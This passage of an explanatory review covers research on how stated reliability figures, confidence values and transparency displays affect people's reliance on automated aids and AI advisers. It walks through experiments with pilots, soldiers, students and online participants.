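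However, the experiment did not fairly test an accurate figure. The researchers chose the ten loans so that the system was right on six. Someone who believed the 75% figure and followed every recommendation would therefore have been right only 60% of the time. That would still have been an improvement for most people, since 20 participants in a pilot study averaged 43% without the system. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect anything less than a moderate effect, so analogies could have a small one.

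Analogies may also fail to help people distinguish between levels of risk. He and colleagues describe an earlier study of medical risks by Barilli and colleagues, in which people rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1. When an analogy accompanied each risk, the ratings fell to 2.5 and 2.1. People felt less worried about both risks but distinguished between them no better. An analogy for an aid's reliability could similarly make people more or less comfortable with every aid without helping them tell a good one from a poor one. Familiar analogies, such as comparing a medical treatment to a car alarm's protection against theft, have done better.

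A figure for each recommendation is more specific than an overall rate, but it may not improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test with visual reasoning puzzles. People got 24.6% right working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% right with an AI's answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw its predicted probability, a heatmap or a written explanation.

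The probabilities may have changed which advice people accepted. Those who saw them recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, the highest rate of any group, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct answers, 75.8% against 84.2%. If an AI is right most of the time, being more sceptical of all its answers would not raise accuracy, because more of the rejected answers would be correct than wrong.

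Such mixed results are common in research on machine-learning advisers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Raees and Papangelis count seven in which an intervention improved this, five in which it made it worse, and six with no explicit effect. The interventions were of many kinds, so the count is weak evidence about reliability figures in particular.

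### Telling operators which way the aid is biased

An aid may also be better at finding one kind of target than another. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, from the Canadian defence research mentioned in the previous section, reports an experiment with 28 soldiers in a virtual environment by day and by night. The soldiers had to detect human targets and identify them as hostile or friendly, with and without an aid that highlighted targets. The researchers made the aid more likely to detect hostile targets, more likely to detect friendly ones, or equally likely to detect both. Soldiers detected targets better with the aid.

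The aid did not label targets as hostile or friendly, but a soldier who knows its bias can use the highlighting to judge how likely a target is to be hostile. Suppose that half of all targets are hostile, and that the aid highlights 80% of hostile targets and 40% of friendly ones. A highlighted target then has a 67% chance of being hostile, compared with 25% for a target that the soldier spots but the aid has not highlighted.

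This makes the finding that Justin Hollands described to Motherboard look more favourable. The aid was biased towards one type of target, not just towards highlighting too much, so participants who knew about the bias were right to favour that type too when identifying targets.

They could easily have trusted the highlighting too much, however. In the example, one highlighted target in three is friendly, so a soldier who treated highlighting as proof of hostility would shoot at friends. A soldier who knew only that the aid favours hostile targets, or even knew the 80% and 40%, would still have to work out how likely a highlighted target is to be hostile, as the airport screener had to do with an alarm. The predictive value, 67%, is again more useful, but it would change whenever the mix of hostile and friendly people changed.

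## What happens when the stated figure and experience disagree?

A developer may state that an aid is 90% reliable, but an operator may find that only 30 of its first 40 outputs (75%) are right. The developer may have tested it on easier cases, or the operator may have had bad luck. Both numbers are somewhat informative, so the operator needs a way to combine them.

### The statement as a starting belief

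The Bayesian learner described earlier starts with an imaginary record of outputs and adds real results to it. A stated figure can supply that record. An operator who gives the 90% figure the weight of 20 observations starts with 18 correct outputs and 2 errors. After 30 correct outputs in 40, the count is 48 out of 60, so the estimate is 80%. If the operator gives the figure the weight of 100 observations, the count is 120 out of 140, and the estimate is about 86%. In general:

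estimate = (weight × stated figure + outputs seen × share of them correct) ÷ (weight + outputs seen)

The table shows the estimates for an aid that keeps getting 75% of its outputs right.

| Stated figure and its weight | After 40 outputs | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, weight 20 | 80.0% | 76.4% | 75.3% |
| 90%, weight 100 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| 60%, weight 20 | 70.0% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
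| 60%, weight 100 | 64.3% | 70.0% | 73.6% |

In this model, a figure 15 points too high does exactly as much harm as one 15 points too low, and experience corrects both errors at the same speed.

The right weight for the stated figure depends on how far the aid's reliability in this job could be from it. A weight of 20 suits an operator who thinks a 90% figure is typically off by about 6.5 percentage points, and a weight of 100 suits one who thinks it is typically off by 3. If the developer tested the aid on 500 cases just like the operator's own, the weight should be 500, and seeing the aid get 30 out of 40 cases right should lower the operator's estimate only to 89%.

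An operator has reason to give the stated figure less weight if the test cases were easier than those at work, if the seller chose them, or if the aid or its surroundings have changed since the test. The same applies if nobody has explained whether "90% reliable" means the hit rate, the overall success rate or something else. An independent test in the same workplace deserves more weight. An operator who hears only a percentage can't judge any of this, which is a reason to state how many cases the test used and where they came from. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest giving people a summary of the data used to train and evaluate a model.

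The operator's results are also evidence about whether the stated figure applies to the job. An aid that is 90% reliable would get 30 or fewer of 40 outputs right only about one time in 200. Suppose an operator gives the 90% figure as much weight as 100 observed outputs, but also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is irrelevant to this job, in which case any level of reliability is equally likely. If the aid then gets 30 of 40 outputs right, the chance that the figure is irrelevant rises to about two in five, and the operator's best estimate of reliability is 81%, instead of the 86% it would be without that doubt. A sensible operator therefore abandons a figure faster when the results are further from it.

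### Do beliefs recover from a wrong figure?

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, tested this by telling each participant that an aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable when it was actually 75% reliable. Participants did two tasks at once with the aid's help, over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

Before using the aid, participants expected it to be as reliable as they had been told. Those told it was 90% reliable quickly lowered their estimates, which after the first day did not differ significantly from the true 75%. Those told 60% still underestimated its reliability at the end of each experiment, even after four days.

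If people give the stated figure a lot of weight, the model above can explain why a low figure has a lasting effect. But then people who were told 90% should have kept overestimating the aid for just as long. The difference may arise because errors affect people more than successes do, as Yang and colleagues found for trust. If someone learns by the delta rule, with a learning rate of 0.045 after an error and 0.03 after a correct output, their estimate for a 75% reliable aid will settle at about 67%. An estimate that starts at 90% passes through the correct value after about 30 outputs. One that starts at 60% has reached only 64% by then and on average never gets to 75%.

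This explanation is incomplete, because it implies that both groups should rate the aid too low after a few hundred outputs, but the group that heard 90% did not do so significantly. Perhaps the statements also had some lasting influence. If everyone tends to underrate such an aid by five points, and hearing a wrong figure moves their final estimate five points towards it, people who heard 90% will arrive at the correct figure of 75% because the two errors cancel out, while people who heard 60% will arrive at 65%.

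People may also learn more from results that fit what they already think. In *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking*, Leong and Zaki (2017) had participants watch advisors predict how a stock would perform. The advisors' accuracy was above, at or below chance. Across three studies, participants overestimated that accuracy and bet on the predictions more than the results justified, despite repeated feedback. Their choices closely fitted a model in which people start out optimistic and favour evidence that agrees with their expectations.

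Someone told that an aid is 60% reliable could likewise take each error as confirmation and pay little attention to its successes. But the same bias would also lead people to keep believing an overstated figure, and Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that experience corrected such a belief within a day. Either the bias is weaker for automated aids than for stock forecasters, or something else, such as a strong reaction to errors, outweighs it.

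### Does a wrong figure change what people do?

Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences between the groups in compliance or reliance, even though participants disagreed about how reliable the aid was. Use of the aid generally stayed the same or increased with experience. The researchers conclude that incorrect statements about its reliability do not appear to affect use.

This could happen for several reasons. The operators' different beliefs may all have been on the same side of the threshold for using the aid. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time without the aid would do better to use it whether they believe it is right 65% or 75% of the time. Having a second task also gives operators a reason to use the aid, largely regardless of its exact reliability. And operators cannot tell from an overall percentage whether to trust alerts more than silences, so they have to learn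 that from the errors they see.

An earlier report from the same university, *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009), suggests that expectations do affect use, at least at first. Its participants read descriptions of systems instead of reliability figures. In the first study, 53 students said they expected automated systems in general to work as intended about 89% of the time. Half then read about a warehouse system from an experienced company that led its industry in testing, and expected it to perform correctly 95% of the time. The other half read about an untested prototype of the same kind, and expected 72%. Expectations also varied much more for the prototype, with a standard deviation of 20 points compared with 4.

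In the main study, 60 students and 60 older adults managed a simulated warehouse. They matched barcodes on incoming packages while trucks filled up at the loading dock. An aid signaled when a truck was full, and participants could check by looking inside, but this hid the barcode task. The aid made only false alarms for half of the participants and only misses for the other half. It was 90% reliable for the first 120 trucks, then dropped without warning to 60% for the last 40.

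During the first 40 trucks (about 20 minutes), students who had read the very favorable description depended on the aid 58% of the time, compared with 40.5% for those who had read about the prototype. Among older adults, the difference was about 5 percentage points and not statistically significant. A smaller preliminary study found a much larger effect, but its analysis included only 13 people.

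Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effect of the descriptions had disappeared by the second block of 40 trucks, but their figures for students don't clearly show this. The gap in compliance between students who had read the two descriptions was 15.8 percentage points in the first block, 15.5 in the second and 10.5 in the third. The gap was no longer statistically significant in the second block, though it had hardly changed in size. With 20 students in each group, the margin of error on such a gap is about 20 points either way, so we can't tell from this study whether or when the effect ended.

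The kind of error the aid made had a clearer effect, which grew over time. In the first block, students complied with 47% of alerts if some were false and 68% if all were true. By the third block the figures were 35% and 72%, and when reliability fell to 60% they were 34% and 79%. Nobody had told the students which kind of error to expect, so they seem to have learned from experience how far they could trust an alert, whatever the descriptions had led them to believe. They did not learn how far to trust silences, since reliance differed little between students whose aid missed full trucks and those whose aid never did.

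A third group heard that the aid was very reliable but could make mistakes, and had misses and false alarms explained to them. They expected the aid to be as reliable as the group given the highly favorable description did, but the students among them depended on it only 35% of the time in the first block. Mayer and colleagues suggest that knowing about the errors made people better at noticing them. Alternatively, the explanation may have made checking seem like part of the job. Either way, information given with a figure can change how much people use an aid without changing how reliable they expect it to be.

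### How much weight do people give a stated figure?

Neither of these experiments shows how many results it takes to outweigh a statement. The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues allow a rough estimate, because they measured how much participants used the model before and after learning how it had performed. The first involved 1,994 people recruited online. For each couple, participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could change their own. Some had been given one of the four accuracy figures, from 60% to 95%, and others had been given none. After 20 couples, they saw their own score and the model's, which was 80%, and then judged 20 more. Half of the participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, which made no significant difference.

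On the first 20 couples, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. Those given no figure behaved much like those told 60% or 70%. This fits the maritime experiments, where uninformed participants started with middling estimates of the aid's reliability.

The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched on the first 20 couples and 1.4% on the second 20. Explained variation depends on the square of the differences between groups, so the differences fell by about half. In the weighting model above, if participants give the statement the weight of n observed results, the differences halve once they have seen n results. This implies that participants gave the statement the weight of about 18 results. The same method gives about 15 for overall agreement with the model and 13 for rated trust.

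These numbers are rough because the calculation assumes that use changes in step with belief and that participants otherwise varied as much after the feedback as before. But all are far below the 500 cases in the researchers' test. Participants knew only that the test used "a large data set", and they were right to be cautious about applying its result to these couples, for whom all four models made the same predictions.

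The second experiment, with 757 people, compared a stated accuracy of 60% with one of 90%. Some participants saw a model that was right about only 11 of the first 20 couples. After they learned this, the stated figure no longer made a significant difference to how often they switched. When the model was right about all 20, participants who had been told 90% still switched significantly more often than those who had been told 60%.

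Each set of results strongly contradicts one of the stated figures. A model that is 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 attempts, and a model that is 60% accurate would get all 20 right about once in 27,000. If people abandon discredited figures, they should have abandoned the 90% figure after the bad results and the 60% figure after the good ones, and the effect of the statement should have disappeared in both cases. It disappeared only after the bad results. This resembles Barg-Walkow and Rogers's finding that a low figure is harder to disregard than a high one.

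This is only a resemblance, though, because the two groups judged different couples and the stated figure had a weaker effect on the first group even before the feedback. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. The stated figure still affected use of the model after participants had seen it get 11 out of 20 right, so poor results do not always cancel the effect of a stated figure. The model's observed accuracy also affected switching, whichever figure people had been told.

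### Learning about oneself at the same time

Participants' use of the model did not simply follow what they learned about its accuracy. In the first experiment, every group agreed with the model more after the feedback than before. This was true even of people who had been told the model was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%, which should have lowered their opinion of it.

However, the feedback also showed participants their own scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model. Someone who expected the model to be 95% accurate and thought they were nearly as good has more reason to follow it after learning that it scored 80% and they scored 60%. Yin and colleagues looked at 176 people who had done better than the model's stated accuracy but worse than its observed accuracy. They switched more after the feedback, by 11 to 23 percentage points depending on the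 group, which suggests that they compared themselves with the model's observed accuracy rather than its stated accuracy. But every participant received feedback, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the increase.

The exception was the model with a stated accuracy of 90% and an observed accuracy of 55%. Participants who had scored below 55% did not follow it significantly more after learning that it had done better than they had, although following it more would have helped them. A badly overstated figure may therefore make people reluctant to use an aid that is still better than they are. Yin and colleagues recommend having people make some predictions of their own before they use a model, so that they can compare its accuracy with theirs.

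Later research also found that people can change their beliefs about an aid's reliability without changing how they use it. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the effects of a model's accuracy with those of its confidence in its predictions. In the supplementary results, differences in confidence accounted for 11% of the variation in how accurate people believed the model to be, but only 0.5% of the variation in how often they switched to its answers. Stated accuracy accounted for much less of the variation in belief (1.6%), but no less of the variation in switching (0.8%).

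Guo and colleagues distinguish between not knowing how accurate an AI is and knowing but still choosing badly. A stated figure can solve the first problem. They suggest the second may need better incentives, better displays or a procedure that forces people to think before deciding.

In the most recent of these studies, *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) found that telling people how accurate a source is does affect how much they use its advice. Participants made a judgement, received advice and then gave a final answer (the judge-advisor method). The advice came from an algorithm, a human expert or a system that combined the two. Participants expected the combined system to be the most accurate, but did not use its advice more than the others'. When they received explicit accuracy information, they used advice from all three sources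 more, and relied more on the accurate sources than on the less accurate ones.

A vague expectation that one kind of advisor is better therefore seems to have less influence than a stated figure. Within each kind, people who thought the advice more accurate also used it more, but this is a correlation. People who are generally open to advice might both rate it higher and follow it more. Cillo and colleagues studied how a figure affects initial use, so their results do not contradict the finding that experience later weakens the figure's effect.

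### When failures are rare

Many aids fail too rarely for an operator to learn much from experience. Hertwig and colleagues studied a similar problem in gambling choices in 2004. They compared people who read the odds of each outcome with people who had to learn them by drawing samples. Rare outcomes had less influence on the choices of those who learned by sampling, partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes.

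The same is true of an aid that fails once in 100 outputs. Two-thirds of operators will see no failure in the first 40. If they go by their own tally, they will put the failure rate at zero. An operator who has seen the same 40 outputs, but was told that the aid is 99% reliable and gives that figure the weight of 100 observations, will put the failure rate at 0.7%, which is closer to the true 1%.

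An older experiment with an automated aid fits this pattern. According to Mayer and colleagues, Chappell (1997) let some participants use a perfectly reliable version of a system for a day before they used a 90% reliable one. These participants were less likely to catch the first failures of the 90% reliable version than participants who had not used the perfect one.

But the comparison with gambling does not apply to most of the experiments in this section. A 75% reliable aid makes about ten errors in 40 outputs, so anyone who gets feedback will see some. People in the gambling research also had either the odds or a sample, while an operator who hears a figure and then uses the aid has both. And people who draw a sample always see the outcome, while an operator who doesn't check the aid may never see it fail, which makes rare failures even easier to underestimate.

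A losing draw from a gamble is an ordinary event, but an aid's error lowers trust more than a success raises it. An operator who sees a rare failure may therefore give it too much weight instead of too little. Telling operators to expect errors could soften this reaction. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) in which pilots who knew that an automated system was imperfect reduced their reliance less after its errors than pilots who did not know.

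### Is it worse to overstate or to understate?

A developer who is unsure of an aid's reliability might quote a low figure to be safe. The results of Barg-Walkow and Rogers suggest that this has a lasting effect on operators' beliefs about the aid. Four days of use did not fully correct those beliefs when the stated figure was 15 points too low, whereas a figure 15 points too high stopped having an effect after a day.

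Overstating an aid's reliability can still cause harm before experience corrects the figure. Mayer and colleagues point out that in some fields a single error can be catastrophic. Their high-expectation group, which was told to expect no errors, followed the aid most when it had the least experience with it. Operators also can't correct an overstated figure unless they find out about the aid's errors. An operator who believes the aid is 90% reliable has less reason to check it, and in a job without feedback will discover fewer of the errors that would show the figure is too high.

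The harm done by a wrong figure also depends on how accurate the operator is. Suppose an aid is 75% reliable and the operator can only choose between its answer and their own. An operator who is right 80% of the time alone should keep their own answer, but a stated figure of 90% will lead them to defer to the aid. An operator who is right 70% of the time alone should follow the aid, but a stated figure of 60% will lead them to ignore it. Evidence from Barg-Walkow and Rogers suggests that overestimates of an aid's reliability fade within a day, while underestimates can last for at least four days, although they found little sign of either in people's behavior.

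## Does a stated figure help when reliability changes with conditions?

An aid that is right 90% of the time in one setting and 10% in another has an overall success rate of 50% if the operator meets both settings equally often. That figure is 40 points off in each setting. It also depends on the mix of settings. If four cases in five come from the good setting, the overall rate rises to 74%, although the aid has not changed.

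Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time without the aid. If they have heard only the 50% figure, they will ignore the aid and stay at 70%. If they know in which setting the aid is reliable, they can follow it there, use their own answers in the other setting, and be right 80% of the time. If each question has only two possible answers, they can reach 90% overall by choosing the opposite of the aid's answer in the setting where it is unreliable.

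Experience alone may not solve the problem. Operators notice some unannounced changes, but if they treat all the aid's results as one record, they will learn its average reliability. For example, if the setting changes every 20 outputs, the estimate of an operator who learns by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03 will drift between about 38% and 62%.

A developer can give operators more useful information in several ways:

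- An explanation of what makes the aid fail, such as poor light. Operators have to judge for themselves how much it matters in a particular case, but they can apply it in places where nobody has tested the aid.
- A separate reliability figure for each condition. Someone has to test the aid in every condition, and operators have to recognise which one they are in.
- A confidence value with each output. This sorts the cases for the operator, but only helps if outputs with higher values really are right more often.

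Confidence values can be accurate without helping operators. If an aid that is right 75% of the time displays "75% confident" with every output, the values are perfectly calibrated but give operators no information beyond the overall figure.

### Telling operators where the aid fails

Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, tested a robot that was either 90% or 10% reliable, the levels used above, depending on the environment it was searching. In virtual reality, participants guarded the perimeter of an area while the robot searched the area for target objects. Participants had either complete or minimal information about the robot's reliability and what affected it, and the consequences of a missed object were either mild or serious.

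Participants with complete information used the robot better, relying on it more when it performed well and less when it performed badly. But their information included both the cause of the changes and the reliability figures, so the experiment can't show which helped. The cause may have mattered more, because when the reliability levels are so far apart, an operator who knows only which environments are bad can already choose the best policy.

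The seriousness of a missed object made no difference to how appropriately people relied on the robot. They may not have taken the simulated risk seriously, but ignoring the seriousness of a miss may also have been sensible. Relying on a 90% reliable robot and checking a 10% reliable one is the best policy whenever the loss from a check is between 10% and 90% of the loss from an error. If a check loses 60% as much as an error, errors could become almost six times as serious without changing the best policy.

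*The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) is less encouraging. Its informed participants did no better than an uninformed group from a previous study, but the two groups may have differed in skill, instructions or equipment. Talone's result is stronger evidence on whether such information helps, because it comes from comparing groups within one experiment.

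### Confidence values for pilots and students

Later research on confidence values often builds on McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). They had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

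This experiment directly compared changing information about reliability with one fixed figure for overall reliability, and pilots did better with the changing information. They had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and were more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than the pilots given the fixed figure. But each group had only 15 pilots, so the real benefit may be smaller than the results suggest.

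*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no such benefit among 131 students. On each of 200 missions, students chose between two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. All the students heard that it was "only reasonably reliable" and got feedback after every mission. About half also saw accurate labels showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60% confidence.

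Students with the labels accepted 89% of correct recommendations and rejected 72% of wrong ones, compared with 88% and 73% without the labels. Yet students did pay attention to the labels. When the aid was labeled highly confident rather than somewhat confident, they accepted more of its correct advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64% against 74%). They also decided faster and rated their workload lower.

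They could have made more use of the higher label. Given their sensitivity, the best response criterion was about −0.2 for the 60% label and −1.2 for the 90% label, where a negative number means a readiness to accept the advice. Their actual criteria averaged −0.23 and −0.53, which was almost exactly right for the 60% label but less than a third of the way from there to the best criterion for the 90% label. On highly confident missions they were right about 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have scored by always accepting the advice.

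### Why the pilots had more to gain

Even perfect use of the labels would not have helped these students much. During practice missions without the aid, they were right about 83% of the time. The table shows the best accuracy an operator of this ability could achieve in a task with two equally likely answers, if the aid spends half its time at each level and errs independently of the operator.

| Aid's two levels | Average | Best accuracy knowing only the average | Best accuracy knowing the level each time |
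|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10%, as in Talone | 50% | 83.0% | 92.6% |
| 89% and 25%, as in McGuirl and Sarter | 57% | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| 90% and 60%, as in Tatasciore and colleagues | 75% | 86.5% | 88.1% |

The potential gain is almost ten points for the first aid, six for the second and less than two for the third. The first two gains are so large partly because the answer of an aid that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer. An operator who ignored the first aid at its 10% level would reach about 88%. The third aid is right more often than not at both levels, so knowing the level rarely changes the best decision. An experiment with 65 people in each group could easily miss a gain of less than two points.

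Tatasciore and colleagues give a similar explanation for the contrast with the pilots. Some pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, which was right only 25% of the time. With two possible answers and no other evidence, that strategy would be right 75% of the time. Rejecting all advice labelled 60% would be right only 40% of the time.

Tatasciore and colleagues also point out that in earlier experiments where graded alarms helped, participants had a second task. Confidence values can show an operator with little time which cases to check. In the vehicle task, the lower label appeared on half of the missions but on 20 of every 25 wrong recommendations. An operator who could check only half of the missions would examine 20 of those 25 errors by following the labels, compared with an average of 12.5 by choosing at random. The students had no other task, so they could examine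 every mission.

People also don't always combine a confidence value well with what they see. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then displayed an accurate estimate of the chance that the image contained a target, which was 75%, 50% or 25%. With clear images, students reported a target on 77%, 52% and 34% of trials respectively, which looks like good calibration.

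Some accompanying rise in false alarms is appropriate, because an operator should need less evidence to say yes when a target is more likely. Spain and Bliss treat the rise as a drawback of showing confidence. A more serious problem is that the students' response rates imply they were right on only about 70% of trials at both the 75% and the 25% level. If they had ignored the images and always said yes at the 75% level and no at the 25% level, they would have been right 75% of the time.

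The aid's reputation also affected how students used its confidence values. Half heard that it was an advanced system with superior test scores, and half heard that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid displayed 75% confidence, the first group reported a target on 20.3 of 24 trials and the second on 17.8, although the value was equally accurate for both. A general description can affect decisions even when the operator has a figure for the particular case.

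### An AI that reports how it does on similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared a fixed figure with two kinds of changing information. Their 272 participants predicted whether people earned more or less than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases they judged 40 more, with feedback on each. Some worked alone. The rest saw the predictions of an AI that was right on 80% of the cases, with different information about its reliability:

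| Information about the AI | Participants' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Predictions only | 79.0% |
| Predictions, after hearing that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Predictions with a confidence value for each | 82.5% |
| Predictions with overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

To produce the last kind of information, the researchers trained a second model to predict where the AI would make mistakes. This model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw how often the AI was right about each group. The researchers considered also showing the reasons for the grouping but thought this would overwhelm people, so participants got no explanation of what made the AI fail.

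Participants given either kind of changing information scored significantly higher than those working alone, but this does not show that changing information was better than the fixed 80% figure. Compared with the fixed figure, scores were 2.9 points higher with the confidence values (standard error about 1.7) and 1.9 points higher with the figures for similar people. The group without an AI took part in a separate batch, so only the comparisons among the other four groups are based on random assignment.

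Compared with seeing predictions alone, being told the 80% figure raised the odds that participants accepted a correct prediction by about a third. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction rose by a similar amount, though that increase was not statistically significant. Participants followed the AI more but did not become better at telling when to follow it. Both kinds of changing information roughly doubled the odds of accepting a correct prediction without significantly changing the odds of accepting a wrong one.

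That average for wrong predictions combines two opposite effects. The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight errors came with suitably low values and four with misleadingly high ones. When the values were low, the odds that participants accepted the error fell by 39% with confidence values and 45% with figures for similar people. When the values were high, the odds rose to 2.8 and 1.9 times those of people who saw only predictions. The differences between the two kinds of information were not significant. How much either kind helps will depend on how many of an AI's errors come with misleadingly high values.

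### When the confidence values are wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering, participants saw advice from a simulated AI that expressed high, medium or low confidence, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right on about 26%.

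The researchers counted eight puzzles as calibrated because the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on these puzzles, but by only 2 points on seven miscalibrated ones, where the AI was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Participants tended to reject correct advice that came with low confidence, and were more likely to give up their own correct answer when wrong advice came with high confidence.

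The results show that labels strongly influence people, but they don't show that good labels add 18 points. All participants saw both sets of puzzles in the same order, so the sets may have differed in difficulty. The gain from advice also depends on how much of it is correct, and no group saw the advice without labels. Eight of the 15 high and low labels pointed in the right direction and seven in the wrong one, so a participant who knew this would have had good reason to ignore them.

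Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the miscalibration, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But people may rate advice as more useful simply because it gave an answer they could recognise as correct. The ratings differed much more between high and low confidence (2.48 against 1.87).

Confidence values can also fail in the conditions where operators most need them, as they did with the Air Force targeting program described earlier. A developer who had foreseen the problem could still warn operators by explaining what makes the aid fail.

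### Showing how the aid reached its answer

Operators can also judge a particular recommendation by looking at how the aid produced it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same experiment as they tested confidence labels. For half of the missions, graphs showed which weather and terrain effects the aid had included and how much each had changed its calculations, so an error could appear as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

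This extra detail, known as transparency, raised accuracy from about 82% to 86%. That is a larger gain than perfect use of the confidence labels could have given students who already knew the aid's average reliability. The graphs contain evidence about the particular mission, whereas a "somewhat confident" label is the same for the 60% of recommendations that are right and the 40% that are wrong. With more detail, students accepted more correct advice (91% compared with 86%) but did not become better at rejecting wrong advice (73% compared with 72%), so they seem to have used the graphs mainly to confirm recommendations. Adding confidence labels did not make the graphs more helpful.

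*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which 193 participants used an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. When the aid's advice came with less detail, people under-used the 65% aid more than the 90% one. More detail removed this difference but did not reduce over-use of the 90% aid. The researchers suggest that people with a highly reliable aid may not look closely at the extra detail. That can be reasonable, since nine checks out of ten will find nothing wrong.

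In that experiment, however, participants scored a success with correct advice only if they accepted it and also correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. More detail makes that judgement easier, so some of the improvement on the under-use measure may have come from participants spotting errors better rather than being more willing to accept good advice.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in two experiments with 208 and 163 people. Participants used forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school because of snow. Seeing the data behind the forecast tended to help most when reliability was lower.

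The school task also shows that operators can sometimes tell which outputs are risky without any confidence value. If schools should close at six inches of snow, a forecast that is two inches too low doesn't change the decision when it predicts three inches, but leads to the wrong one when it predicts four. An operator who knows the typical size of the error can see that a forecast close to six inches is riskier to act on than one far from it, even if a single reliability figure covers both.

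Urging people to be careful seems to help less. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a prompt to take their time and check the display. The prompts did not improve how accurately they used the advice, but greater transparency did. Such a prompt contains no new evidence about whether the advice is right.

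## Why do operators under-use highly reliable aids even when told the figure?

Operators who know that an aid is right more than 90% of the time still overrule it so often that they are less accurate than the aid alone. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, and telling operators the figure could address only some of them.

### How far short do informed operators fall?

Bartlett and McCarley had participants imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into two strains. Each sample was an image of blue and orange dots, with about 52% in one colour and 48% in the other. The instructions explained that testing had shown the aid to be right 93% of the time and wrong 7%. On aided trials, the aid's answer appeared before the image. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. They practised for 50 trials alone and 50 with the aid, then did 100 of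 each that counted.

Across three experiments, the 108 participants analyzed were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. If they had always repeated the aid's answers, they would have been right 93% of the time. Someone of their ability who made the best use of those answers could have reached about 95%. The table compares their sensitivity with the aid to the sensitivity they would have had under each strategy described earlier.

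| Strategy | Participants' d′ compared with it |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting, graded aid | 1.00 lower |
| Equal weighting, graded aid | 0.92 lower |
| Optimal criterion shift, yes-or-no aid | 0.69 lower |
| Either says yes | 0.46 lower |
| Best decides | 0.29 lower |
| Probability matching | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip | 0.27 higher |

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54, less than half of the 1.23 they could have gained from an optimal criterion shift. The comparison is fair because the aid's errors were unrelated to how hard an image was to judge.

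In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a numerical rating of the strength of its evidence. Participants heard that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. Under the formula that generated the ratings, an answer rated 2.14 was almost certain to be right, while one rated 0.2 had only a 65% chance. Ratings below 0.5 appeared on about 14% of trials but accompanied two-thirds of the aid's errors. A participant who followed the aid except on those trials would have been right nearly 96% of the time. But the aid raised d′ by about as much in the experiments with ratings (0.48 and 0.58) as in the one without (0.55), so participants seem to have ignored the ratings.

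A clearer format didn't solve the problem. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley) tested whether people would combine an aid's judgements with their own more efficiently if the display were easier to understand. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) lists the formats as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, and verbal descriptions with a spatial element. The aid improved performance, but participants used it inefficiently in every format.

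Everyone in the three dot experiments of 2017 was told the 93% figure. The results therefore show that knowing the figure is not enough for people to use the aid well, but they cannot show whether participants would have done worse without it.

### Is the problem worse with better aids?

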